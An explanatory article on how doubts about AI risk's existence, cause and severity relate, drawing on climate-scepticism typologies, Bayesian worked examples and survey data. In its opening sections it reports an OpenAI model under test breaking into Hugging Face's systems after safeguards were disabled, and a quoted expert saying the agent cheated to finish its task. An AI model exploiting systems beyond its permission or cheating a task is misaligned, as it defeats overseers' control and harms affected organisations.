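# Doubt about advanced AI risk and whether evidence on one claim changes belief in the others

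## The three claims and what it means to doubt them

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals its makers didn't intend. Some researchers think the harm could include human extinction. Many people, including some AI researchers, doubt some or all of this, and in different ways. Researchers studying climate opinion faced the same problem in the 2000s, when the label "climate sceptic" covered people who disagreed with each other about what was false. Their way of sorting those doubts is a good starting point for sorting doubts about AI risk.

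A person can easily hold one of these doubts without the others. In Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a writer for the conservative American site accepts that an OpenAI model being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer blames the engineers, who disabled safeguards, watched the model exploit a vulnerability and let the experiment continue. The writer argues that AI "remains a tool" and that those who treat it as an "autonomous, apocalyptic force" dramatize events beyond what the facts support.

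It would be accurate to call this writer a sceptic about AI risk, but the word hides which of these claims the writer doubts:

- The existence claim: advanced AI poses a real danger of serious harm.
- The attribution claim: the danger comes from particular systems and what they do, not from their users, a faulty set-up or AI in general.
- The severity claim: the harm would be very large, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control.

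The Townhall writer rejects the attribution claim, at least for this incident, and plainly doubts the severity claim. It is harder to tell whether the writer believes the existence claim. The writer accepts that one break-in happened, but someone can accept that without believing that advanced AI poses a danger of serious harm. However, the writer also wants engineers to answer for removing the guardrails, which suggests the writer thinks the system could do harm. "Doubt" here means any lack of belief in a claim, from mild uncertainty to flat rejection.

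### Rahmstorf's typology

The climate scheme comes from Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who published it in German in *Die Klimaskeptiker* (2004) and in English in *The climate sceptics* (2005). Trend sceptics deny that the planet is warming. Attribution sceptics accept the warming but attribute it to natural causes. Impact sceptics think the warming is harmless or even beneficial. SourceWatch's wiki profile *Stefan Rahmstorf* quotes him as saying that the camps quarrel in internet forums, "sometimes ferociously".

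| Climate doubt | What the person doubts | AI counterpart | An AI objection of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | The planet is warming | Doubt about the existence claim | AI has no body, so it cannot hurt anyone |
| Attribution | Humans cause the warming | Doubt about the attribution claim | The engineers left the door open |
| Impact | The warming will do much harm | Doubt about the severity claim | Mishaps will stay small enough to correct |

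*Uncertain Climate* (Poortinga, Spence and colleagues, 2011) treats Rahmstorf's scheme as a series of steps, in which an attribution sceptic may accept the trend and an impact sceptic accepts both the trend and the human cause. Rahmstorf's wording does not require impact sceptics to accept both, since someone could think the warming is natural and harmless. This looser reading suits AI better. The Townhall writer, for example, doubts both attribution and severity, and so does not fit any single step.

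Poortinga and colleagues also warn that climate scientists built the typology to describe the arguments of an organised counter-movement, and that ordinary people may not divide the subject this way. The warning applies equally to AI, because the distinction between the three claims is also an analyst's, and surveys are needed to establish whether the public draws it.

### Where the map fails

Warming is a measured trend, whereas most of what worries people about advanced AI has not happened. Rahmstorf (2008), in *Anthropogenic Climate Change*, makes this difference precise by distinguishing two statements. Statement A is a forecast that greenhouse gas emissions will lead to significant warming. Statement B is a claim about the record so far, that human activities have already noticeably changed the climate. A does not depend on B, because climate scientists would still have reached A if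 natural variability had masked the human signal or the data had been too poor to detect it.

Trend scepticism denies a claim about what has already happened. The existence claim about AI is mostly a forecast, so a person could explain away every AI incident to date without refuting it.

The parallel between the climate and AI forecasts holds only up to a point. Rahmstorf's forecast can stand without B because it has independent support. Carbon dioxide had risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to above 380 when he wrote, known emissions account for the rise, and several independent methods roughly agree on how much warming a doubling would bring (3°C, give or take 1.5). The AI forecast has arguments behind it but no comparable quantity that researchers can estimate by independent methods. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, is impatient with doubters, but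 even he concedes that the evidence is weaker for superintelligent systems, because they do not exist and nobody can test them. Since the AI forecast has less independent support, incidents should probably count for more in judging it than a run of warm years does in judging the climate forecast.

Part of this gap comes from how old the debate is. Campaign Strategy's *Sustaining disbelief*, a text for campaigners, describes the climate debate as moving from existence to consequence, detection, attribution and then response. "Existence" meant asking whether the models could be right, when climate change was still a forecast and not yet an observed trend.

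Attribution also differs between the two cases, but for a different reason. In AI the word has two senses that climate research never had to distinguish. It can mean identifying which systems the danger comes from, either frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or AI of every kind. It can also mean identifying what caused a particular harm, whether the model, the person using it, or the set-up around it. In the climate case the rival cause is nature, which leaves nobody to regulate, whereas every possible cause in AI involves people. The Townhall writer, for example, doesn't blame the model but wants the company's staff held to account.

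The rival causes in AI are also compatible, so asking which one was responsible is a slightly bad question. A missing safeguard explains why nothing stopped the model, but not why the model did something that needed stopping. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who says the agent has "not gone rogue" but cheated to finish its task. This is compatible with the attribution claim, even though it sounds like a denial, because the claim requires only that the system's conduct be a source of danger, not that the system be malicious.

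Yampolskiy thinks the strongest argument that AI is dangerous is that somebody could build a malevolent system on purpose. This argument is good support for the existence claim, but it counts against the attribution claim because the danger then starts with a person.

Finally, the severity claim about AI involves much more harm than the impact claim about climate. An impact sceptic expects little harm from warming, but a person can doubt the severity claim while expecting AI disasters that kill thousands. The existence claim about AI already includes serious harm, whereas a warming trend could in principle be harmless. Somebody who thinks advanced AI will do no harm therefore denies the existence claim, though Rahmstorf would classify the equivalent view about climate as impact scepticism. Findings about climate impact sceptics are thus relevant to both the existence and severity claims about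 AI, but don't correspond exactly to either.

### Rejection, uncertainty and ambivalence

Poortinga and colleagues distinguish three attitudes that surveys tend to conflate. They reserve "scepticism" for strongly held disbelief or rejection. Uncertainty is a weaker sense of conviction about whether something is so, and ambivalence is having conflicting feelings or beliefs. A person who calls AI catastrophe impossible rejects the severity claim, one who has no idea is uncertain about it, and one who relies on a chatbot every day but fears where it leads is ambivalent.

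Ambivalence probably matters more for AI than for climate change. Poortinga and colleagues cite British research in which very few people saw any benefit in climate change, whereas people choose to use AI products. Ambivalence is hard to measure, though, because they also report that "mixed feelings" questions may pick up plain uncertainty.

Even the share of people who reject a claim can depend on the question. Hope (2013), writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes a British poll in which 19 per cent said the climate was not changing, but only 2 per cent of the same respondents chose "no such thing" when asked about causes. If questions about a measured trend can produce such a gap, AI surveys that ask separately about danger and its causes could easily produce one too.

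### Doubts about the response and the timing

Response scepticism is doubt that action against a danger would work or be worthwhile, and some people hold it while accepting that the danger is real. The term comes from Capstick and Pidgeon (2013), in *What is climate change scepticism?*, who ran discussion groups with 47 people in Bristol in 2010 and then put twenty statements to a British sample of 500 in 2011. They looked for statements whose answers rose and fell together, and found two main kinds of doubt. Epistemic scepticism concerns climate change as a physical phenomenon and the science behind it. Response scepticism included statements such as that there is no point in acting when no one else does, or that it is already too late.

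Someone who says it is too late to act on climate change presumes that there is a problem. Capstick and Pidgeon therefore conclude that a response sceptic cannot be called wrong in the same way as someone who makes an error about the science. Response scepticism was also more strongly associated with a lack of concern (a partial correlation of −0.40 with concern, against −0.25 for epistemic scepticism). The two types did not separate perfectly, since the statement that climate change is a "scam" grouped with the response doubts. Impact scepticism fitted neither type.

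The distinction also applies to AI, but the correlations don't carry over, because several of the statements are about what one person can achieve and AI has no obvious counterpart to recycling. A better example for AI is someone who believes all three claims but thinks an international treaty is hopeless.

Doubts about the messenger also differ between climate change and AI. In Capstick and Pidgeon's data, complaints about alarmist media and environmentalists were associated with epistemic scepticism. With AI, people may instead distrust the company selling the product. Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who accepts that language models can break into systems but suspects OpenAI of stressing the danger to advertise how powerful its models are.

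Doubt about timing is also separate, since a person may think superintelligent AI would be catastrophic but is centuries away. Rahmstorf's scheme does not include this doubt because the warming had already begun. Yampolskiy lists the AI version as "Too Far" and answers that safety methods may also take a long time to develop and that superintelligent AI has some chance of arriving early. His answer addresses what to do under uncertainty but gives no reason to expect an early arrival, so a person could accept all of it and keep the same forecast.

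### Cataloguing objections as mistakes

Yampolskiy's catalogue has 35 named objections under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The headings group objections by subject, so a single heading can include doubts about different claims. The technical objections include that AI without a body cannot hurt us (existence), that AI can be just a tool (closest to attribution) and that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic (severity). "AI can't be safe", which he lists under AI safety, is a response doubt when people use it to call safety research a waste. One ethical objection, "let the smarter beings win", is none of these kinds of doubt, because the people who make it accept that AI may replace humanity but deny that this would be bad.

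Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". The two surveys define denial and scepticism differently. In 2021 Yampolskiy used "denial" for dismissing the risk from existing systems and "scepticism" for doubting the risk from future superintelligent ones. In the 2023 survey, a denialist dismisses the danger altogether, while a sceptic accepts some potential for harm but doubts its extent. This is close to the distinction between doubting that the risk exists and doubting its severity.

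Both surveys treat doubt largely as error. The 2021 definition of denial includes "unwarranted doubt" that contradicts a scientific consensus, and Yampolskiy's main remedy is education. As evidence of consensus, he points to open letters and industry coalitions, which show agreement that safety deserves resources but not that extinction is likely. Yet when objectors appeal to the majority of AI researchers, he replies that nobody gets to vote on the truth, which is inconsistent with his own appeal to consensus.

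His argument about motives is stronger. Researchers and companies whose income depends on AI do have reasons to play down its dangers, and he distinguishes politicised scepticism, which is motivated by something other than understanding, from intellectual scepticism. Some of the objections he collects are also very weak. For example, the fact that machines have never killed millions does not show that they never will.

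But many of the objections are reasoned positions. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, compares designing specific safeguards now to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom they also cite, expects AI systems to fail in smaller ways before any failure that could cause extinction, and expects people to learn from the smaller failures. He puts the chance of things going well by default at 90 per cent, but he is hardly in denial, since he still allows a one-in-ten chance of things going badly and works on the problem.

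Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argues that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of conditions, any one of which could fail. For any single chain, the arithmetic supports him. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, a chain of five steps has about a 33 per cent chance of reaching the end, and a chain of ten has about an 11 per cent chance. A good reply is that there are many chains, and Yampolskiy says elsewhere that the pathways to dangerous AI are countless. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy instead call the argument incorrect on the grounds that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. Present harm is evidence for the existence claim, but Shermer doubted the severity claim, and they assume that evidence for the first also supports the second.

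### What "relate" can mean

Whether a change in one doubt changes the others is a different question from whether the doubts occur together, or whether a change in one should change the others. These three questions are easy to confuse.

A survey taken at one time can show whether people who doubt one claim tend to doubt the others. Poortinga and colleagues found that the climate doubts were strongly interrelated in Britain in 2010. A common cause such as political values could have produced all of these doubts, even if none of them ever influenced another. The same could be true of any similar pattern in AI surveys.

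To learn whether a change in one belief changes another, researchers need experiments or repeated interviews with the same people. Evidence transfer is a change in belief about one claim produced by evidence about another. For example, it occurs if an investigation persuades a reader that engineers, not the model, caused a break-in, and the reader also comes away thinking extinction is less likely. But news of an incident usually contains both evidence that harm can happen and evidence about its cause, so a reader who revises both beliefs may just be responding to two pieces of evidence.

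People can also change their beliefs when they should not. Rahmstorf gives the example of the argument that if the Middle Ages were warmer than today, recent warming is natural and nobody need worry about emissions. Neither conclusion follows. A post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, explains that a warm medieval period would show only that natural causes can produce large warming, which scientists already knew.

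In the AI version, someone reasons from "the engineers failed to prevent it" to "the model was not the cause" and then to "catastrophe is unlikely". The last step is not always a fallacy here. Finding that the engineers were at fault is mildly reassuring if such errors are easy to fix, but it is a reason to think catastrophe more likely if companies will keep making them with more capable models.

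## Theory of how belief in one claim bears on another

Whether news about one claim should change a person's belief in another depends on how the person connected the two beforehand. Probability theory can express that connection exactly, and a model with only three claims can show when the change is rational and how large it should be.

### A worked model

Write E for the existence claim, A for the attribution claim and S for the severity claim. A implies E, because danger cannot come from particular systems if there is no danger. S also requires E. Now take a person with the following beliefs, where P(S | A) means the probability of S given that A is true:

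- P(E) = 0.6
- P(A | E) = 0.5
- P(S | A) = 0.2
- P(S | E, not A) = 0.05
- P(S | not E) = 0

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and another person could hold quite different ones without making a mistake.

Catastrophe can come about in two ways. A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The case where the danger is real but A is false also has a probability of 0.3, and contributes 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. P(S) is therefore 0.075. Here is what happens when the person learns something for certain:

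| The person learns | P(E) | P(A) | P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| E | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| E and not A | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Not S | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0 |

The case of E and not A matters most for AI incidents. Here, someone learns that the danger is real but comes from a faulty set-up. They are now certain of the danger but rationally consider catastrophe less likely than before. Most of their original probability of catastrophe (0.06 out of 0.075) depended on the systems themselves being the source of the danger, which they have now ruled out.

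The same news can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a doubter starts with P(E) = 0.2 and agrees with all the other numbers. The doubter's P(S) doubles from 0.025 to 0.05. For a firm believer with P(E) = 0.9, P(S) falls from 0.1125 to 0.05. On these numbers, P(S) doesn't change for someone who starts with P(E) = 0.4, so a confirmed incident blamed on the set-up should make people below that point more worried and people above it less worried.

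All of this assumes that danger from the systems is worse than danger from people or set-ups, and not everyone would agree. Yampolskiy's greatest worry was that somebody would build a malevolent system on purpose. Someone who shares that worry might set P(S | E, not A) at 0.3 instead of 0.05, in which case P(S) starts at 0.15 and rises to 0.3 on learning E and not A. Someone who expects companies to keep repeating their errors might also set it high. Blaming the set-up therefore has no fixed effect on fear of catastrophe, and a study should not assume one if it is trying to find out how the two are related.

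Transfer in the other direction, from severity back to existence, is weak in this model. Learning that catastrophe will not happen lowers P(E) only from 0.60 to about 0.57, because the person never thought catastrophe likely and so the news is no great surprise. The formula is

P(E | not S) = P(E) × (1 − P(S | E)) / (1 − P(S)) = 0.6 × 0.875 / 0.925.

But the effect is weak only because of the probabilities chosen. If someone thinks that a real danger would very probably be catastrophic, with P(S | E) = 0.8, rejecting S would lower their belief in E from 0.60 to 0.23. People who treat "AI is dangerous" and "AI could kill everyone" as nearly the same claim should lose most of their belief in the first if they give up the second.

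Real evidence is also less conclusive than this. An investigation that finds the set-up at fault doesn't prove that the danger is real in general, or that the systems are never its source. Suppose such a report would appear with probability 0.3 if A is true, 0.6 if the danger is real but A is false, and 0.2 if there is no real danger, and that it bears on S only through E and A. The original person's P(E) then rises from 0.60 to 0.77, and P(A) falls from 0.30 to 0.26. P(S) hardly changes, from 0.075 to 0.077, because the two effects nearly cancel. A pollster who asked only about extinction would find almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the report hadn't affected the person's beliefs.

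### Trust in the source

Evidence can also transfer between claims that have no logical connection, if the same source makes both. Suppose a reader gives a research institute a 0.5 chance of being reliable. A reliable institute's claims are right with probability 0.9, and an unreliable one's with probability 0.5. Investigators then confirm the institute's first claim. The reader's trust should rise to

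0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64.

Belief in the institute's other claims should rise too. Suppose it has also warned of an AI catastrophe. A reliable institute would give this warning with probability 0.9 if catastrophe were coming and 0.1 if it were not, while an unreliable one would give it with probability 0.5 in either case. A reader who started at P(S) = 0.075 would move to 0.16 after hearing only the warning, and to 0.20 if the first claim had also been confirmed. The first claim could have been about anything, such as how much electricity data centres use.

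In this example, a refuted claim lowers trust more than a confirmed claim raises it. If investigators refute the first claim, trust drops from 0.5 to 0.17, and the reader's belief in catastrophe after the warning is only 0.10. The drop is larger than the gain because a reliable source is seldom wrong, while even an unreliable source is right half the time. An institute that exaggerates one incident could therefore reduce belief in its long-range warnings by more than an accurate description would have raised it.

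Experiments are harder to interpret because evidence for one claim can also change how much readers trust its source. If a laboratory reports a real break-in and readers then worry more about extinction, they may have inferred from the existence of the risk that it is severe, or they may have decided that the laboratory is honest and remembered that it also warns about extinction. Researchers could separate these explanations by using evidence from a source that has never commented on extinction.

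Trust also depends on what a source would have said if the danger were not real. Thickstun, for example, suspects that OpenAI stresses danger to advertise its models. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not it were true, the warning is not evidence of danger, even for a reader with no opinion about AI.

### Why the same evidence can move people apart

The doubter and the believer in the worked model moved in opposite directions but ended up with the same belief. People's beliefs sometimes move further apart instead. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can be rational, although psychologists have often treated it as proof of irrationality.

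One example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob both glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. They agree about the evidence and about what good chess looks like, but they draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about which color Smith is playing.

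Jern and colleagues generalise this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables directly influence one another. They consider people who agree on the diagram and the strength of each influence but differ in their starting beliefs. If background variables can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, everyone must update in the same direction. People can update in opposite directions if a background variable can also affect the evidence by another path. Any network that allows people to converge by updating in opposite directions also allows them to diverge, given other starting beliefs, so it is inconsistent to call convergence reasonable and divergence always irrational.

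The case closest to an AI incident is a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, which Jern and colleagues reinterpret. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have thought breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant contains them (a "fault-tolerant" view), while opponents may have thought a safe plant doesn't break down (a "fault-free" view).

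The idea is easy to put into numbers for AI. Suppose the probability of seeing a contained failure is as follows (these figures are illustrative too):

| Background view | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fault-free | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Ann and Ben both accept the table. Ann is 90 per cent sure of the fault-tolerant view and puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 30 per cent. Ben is only 10 per cent sure of the view and puts that chance at 70 per cent. When they hear of a contained failure, Ann's estimate of that chance falls to 20 per cent and Ben's rises to 87 per cent.

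Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the nuclear experiment cannot rule this out. They also checked that such cases aren't extremely rare. In simulations of 20,000 trials each, with the probabilities set at random, people's beliefs diverged in about 5 to 12 per cent of trials, depending on the network and how the probabilities were drawn.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people revise their beliefs as a Bayesian would. They recruited 417 people online and showed them how common four fictional diseases were. The diseases belonged to two classes, and participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two contradictory test results, chosen so that a Bayesian would become more certain of the first judgement in one condition, become less certain in another, and stay as certain as before in a control condition. The researchers also asked some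 participants which test was more likely to be accurate. Among these participants, 43 per cent became more certain in the condition where a Bayesian would, compared with 22 per cent in the control condition, and 63 per cent became less certain in the condition where a Bayesian would, compared with 39 per cent in the control condition.

The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems right. Many people gave the wrong response, and without the extra question the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain. Participants also had no stake in which class a fictional disease belongs to. The experiment is good evidence that people can adjust for background beliefs in that situation, but it cannot show that they do so when they care about the answer.

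### A network for climate belief

In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) built a network of this kind for climate belief and fitted it to survey answers from 325 Americans and 400 Australians. Some participants had read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In the network, a person's worldview, measured by support for free markets, influences both belief in human-caused warming and trust in climate scientists. Belief and trust together determine how strongly the person expects scientists to agree.

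The results depend mainly on how probable a scientific consensus seems to someone who thinks the warming claim is false and distrusts climate scientists. The fitted value was 0.84 in the United States and 0.48 in Australia. Such an American already expects scientists to agree, even though they are wrong, so hearing that they agree does not count against this person's view. For Americans who accept the claim and trust the scientists, the fitted value was slightly lower, at 0.77. News of a consensus is therefore slightly better evidence that the claim is false and the scientists are untrustworthy than that the claim is true and they are trustworthy.

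With the values fitted to American data, a person at the extreme free-market end of the scale starts with a belief in human-caused warming of 0.18 and trust in climate scientists of 0.28. Learning of the consensus lowers belief to about 0.08 and trust to about 0.07. The message lowers both at once, whereas in the simple trust route the source's reputation changed first and belief followed. This happens because someone who thinks human-caused warming is false has to explain why so many scientists agree on it.

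Cook and Lewandowsky interpret the 0.84 as an expectation that scientists would collude to fabricate a consensus or fall into groupthink. This interpretation goes a bit beyond the data, because the figure comes from fitting the network, not from asking people about collusion. Some of these participants may just have heard many times that scientists agree. Cook and Lewandowsky say they cannot explain why the two countries differ, and they leave open whether expecting a fabricated consensus is rational. Even if a network shows that someone updated correctly, their starting belief may be absurd.

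The structure of this network applies to AI better than its numbers do. Someone who thinks AI companies hype their products may expect warnings from them even if there is no danger, and so may respond to a new warning by trusting them less. But the severity claim has no equivalent of the 97 per cent figure. It is also unclear whether distrust of AI companies would raise or lower belief in a danger, since a company may exaggerate it to look powerful or play it down to avoid regulation.

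Dorst raises a more basic objection to using these models to defend polarisation. *Rational Polarization* argues that standard Bayesian models cannot make *predictable* polarisation rational, whatever background beliefs or patterns of trust they include. A standard Bayesian's present opinion must equal the average of their possible later opinions, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Dorst calls this the "martingale property" in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, a shorter piece for general readers. The trust example has this property. The reader expects investigators to confirm the institute's claim with probability 0.7, which would take trust to 0.64, and to refute it with probability 0.3, which would take trust to 0.17. The weighted average is 0.5, where the reader began.

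People can often predict which way their opinions will change. A student who joins a very political group of friends may know beforehand which way the group's arguments will shift their views. Dorst thinks this can still be rational, but only if we drop some standard Bayesian assumptions. For AI, the objection applies to people who can already tell that the next incident, whatever its details, will make them more convinced of what they think now. It doesn't apply just because a pollster can predict this, since the pollster may know things they don't.

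### From a disliked conclusion back to the premises

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. In all the models so far, people reason from evidence to conclusions, but a motivated reasoner starts from an unwelcome conclusion and looks for a premise to reject.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants P(S) in the worked model to be 0.03 instead of 0.075. The engineer could get that result either by lowering P(E) from 0.6 to 0.24 or by keeping P(E) at 0.6 and denying the attribution claim altogether. Before any incident, the existence claim is easy to deny. After a well-documented break-in, it is hard to deny that anything dangerous happened but easy to argue about whose fault it was, so one would expect motivated doubt to focus on attribution.

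People may dislike a conclusion because it is frightening or bad for their income, or because it seems to require a remedy they oppose. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that opposition to the remedy explains part of the division over climate science. On their account, American conservatives' doubts come partly from a conflict between their values and the solutions people most often propose. Duke Today (2014), their university's news service, quotes Campbell as saying that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". Solution aversion isn't limited to conservatives, since Campbell and Kay also report it about crime among people who support gun control.

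Campbell also says that a proposed solution should not, logically, influence belief in the problem. This is true of the solution itself, but who proposes it can be relevant. If a large AI company warns of catastrophe and recommends licences that only large companies could afford, a rival has some reason to suspect the warning. This is the trust route again, because the rival is using the proposed solution as evidence about the source. The rival's doubt is solution aversion if the rival would also doubt the same warning from someone with nothing to gain.

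The three AI claims support different remedies, so solution aversion predicts a more specific pattern of doubt than a general dislike of bad news does. Accepting the existence claim might mean accepting only more testing. The attribution claim supports rules for the developers of particular systems, whereas blaming users supports punishing misuse. The severity claim is the usual argument for a pause or an international treaty. Someone who objects only to a pause can therefore comfortably accept the first two claims. If solution aversion affects belief, the claim that people doubt should change with the remedy under discussion.

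A remedy that people like should have the reverse effect. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, call this "solution attraction" and study both effects on how prominent an issue seems to liberals and conservatives. Judging an issue prominent is different from believing that it exists or is severe, since a person can think a danger is real and still rank it below other problems.

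Motivated reasoning also has a social form. *Bounded rationality*, a Cultural Cognition Project blog post on climate opinion, argues that an ordinary person's mistake about the climate has no effect on the climate, but that disagreeing with friends about it can do that person serious harm. Agreeing with the group is then a rational way to protect oneself. This differs from Bayesian rationality because the belief benefits the person whether or not it is true. The incentive exists only where a position has become a sign of group membership. If positions on AI risk have not yet become such signs, the incentive should be weaker for AI than for climate.

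### When motive and distrust look the same

A reader may barely react to a warning about AI catastrophe because of motivated reasoning, or because they distrust its source. In the trust model, if a reader with no motive to dismiss the warning gives the institute only a 0.1 chance of being reliable, the warning moves P(S) from 0.075 to 0.087, a change too small for most surveys to detect.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that the evidence researchers usually cite for motivated reasoning about climate change is equally consistent with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data in the usual studies. Someone may reject a report by climate scientists because they want it to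 be false, or because they think climate scientists are unreliable.

Asking people how good the evidence is doesn't help much. In a 1979 experiment on the death penalty, supporters and opponents each rated the study that agreed with them as better. The psychologists who ran it accepted that this could be reasonable, since anyone should be suspicious of a report of a miracle cure. They objected that people then became more confident by relying on evidence they had selectively discounted. Jern and colleagues reply that a Bayesian may do this. If two results conflict, a Bayesian will think the less plausible one is probably a mistake, and can then count the other as support.

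Motivated reasoning and honest distrust of a source can produce the same results in some studies, but other designs can help separate them. Researchers can measure trust before showing people any evidence, or attribute the same evidence to different sources for different people. They can also keep the evidence and the source the same and vary only the proposed remedy. If belief in the problem then changes with the remedy, honest distrust is a poor explanation, unless the new remedy made the source look less honest. None of these designs would detect a further possibility, that sincere distrust may have begun as motivated reasoning years earlier.

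If people doubt AI warnings because they distrust the companies that issue them, a more independent messenger should help. But if they doubt the warnings because they fear regulation, a new messenger with the same proposals should make little difference.

### Static and dynamic constraint

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, distinguishes static from dynamic constraint. Static constraint is how well one of a person's beliefs predicts the others at a single time. Dynamic constraint is how much a change in one belief makes the person change related beliefs.

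Static and dynamic constraint can each exist without the other. If people picked up their beliefs as a package from a party, for instance, they could show static constraint without dynamic constraint. The reverse could happen in a population where everybody updates perfectly but people disagree about how bad the danger would be if it were real. The people most certain that the danger exists might happen to be those who think it manageable, so belief in existence and belief in severity would hardly correlate. Evidence about existence would still move both beliefs in every person.

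Coppock and Green (2022) point out that researchers have paid much less attention to dynamic constraint than to static constraint. They cite an estimate that only about 20 to 40 per cent of the American public has statically constrained opinions across different areas of policy. The three AI claims are about one subject and are partly linked by logic, so static constraint among them should be higher, although people who have never thought about AI risk may not notice the links.

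The theories make the following predictions for surveys and experiments:

| Theory | Beliefs at one time | After evidence about one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent updating | Few people believe the severity claim but not the existence claim | Existence evidence raises severity belief; blaming the set-up can raise or lower it |
| Trust in the source | Beliefs follow trust in whoever makes the claims | Other claims by the same source gain or lose belief, even without a logical link |
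| Different background views | Groups with different views of failure or of experts disagree | One incident can move groups apart, and their earlier views explain the direction |
| Motivated reasoning | Beliefs fit people's politics or interests | Unwelcome evidence has less effect than welcome evidence from an equally trusted source |
| Solution aversion | Doubt goes with dislike of the proposed remedy | A different remedy changes belief although the evidence is the same |
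| Package of beliefs without transfer | Beliefs correlate | The other beliefs stay where they were |

Several of these can be true together, and their predictions about beliefs at one time overlap so much that a single survey can rarely distinguish between them. Experiments do better but need to be large. Suppose the person in the worked model reads a short text in an experiment and raises P(E) from 0.60 to 0.70, which would be a large effect for such a text. P(S) should then rise only from 0.075 to 0.0875, or 1.25 percentage points. If people's answers about catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. A smaller experiment could therefore find no transfer from existence to severity even if participants were updating exactly as they should.

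## Climate surveys of existence, cause and severity

A survey taken at one time can measure only static constraint. The British survey by Poortinga and colleagues is especially useful here because it deliberately covered all three of Rahmstorf's climate doubts, and they knew of no earlier study that had.

Between January and March 2010, the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people aged 15 or over in their homes. In the previous months, the press had covered leaked emails from researchers at the University of East Anglia and an error about melting glaciers in a report by the UN's climate panel. The winter was also unusually harsh.

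The survey had two questions on each doubt. The table gives the share of people who chose the doubting answer.

| Doubt | Question and doubting answer | Everyone | Those who say the climate is changing | Those who say it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Is the world's climate changing? No | 15% | – | – |
| Trend | I am uncertain that climate change is really happening: agree | 28% | 20% | 63% |
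| Attribution | What causes it? Mainly or entirely natural processes | 18% | 14% | 37% |
| Attribution | Most scientists agree that humans are causing it: disagree | 21% | 17% | 40% |
| Impact | Its seriousness is exaggerated: agree | 40% | 31% | 76% |
| Impact | It is uncertain what the effects will be: agree | 69% | 69% | 71% |

In a similar survey in 2005, only 4 per cent had said that the climate was not changing.

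### How firm the gradient is

Poortinga and colleagues see a gradation in these answers, from rare denial that the climate is changing to common but milder uncertainty about the effects. However, the two ends differ in strength as well as subject. The 15 per cent denied outright that the climate is changing, whereas the 69 per cent only agreed that the effects are uncertain, which scientists also think. People who denied the change were hardly more likely to agree with this statement than people who accepted it, so it probably doesn't measure scepticism. A fairer comparison is between the 28 per cent who were uncertain that climate change was happening and the 40 per cent who called it exaggerated, which reduces the gap from 54 points to 12.

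Other wordings can reverse the order. In Capstick and Pidgeon's British survey a year later, 46 per cent agreed that there was too much conflicting evidence to know whether climate change was actually happening, while 31 per cent agreed that people would be able to cope with its consequences.

Doubt about the cause has no fixed place in the order either. Poortinga and colleagues cite a 2009 Eurobarometer poll in which 30 per cent of Europeans agreed that carbon dioxide has only a marginal effect on the climate, and 27 per cent said the seriousness of climate change was exaggerated. In the UK the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Results also depend on the answers offered. In the 2010 survey nearly half chose "partly natural, partly human", and only 31 per cent chose mainly or entirely human causes. Carbon Brief's *Does British belief in climate change really go up and down?* compares polls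 that offered a straight choice between human and natural causes, in which 43 to 68 per cent blamed humans. It warns that large differences between polls are probably due to differences in the questions. AI surveys need a middle option even more, because an AI incident can have more than one of the proposed causes.

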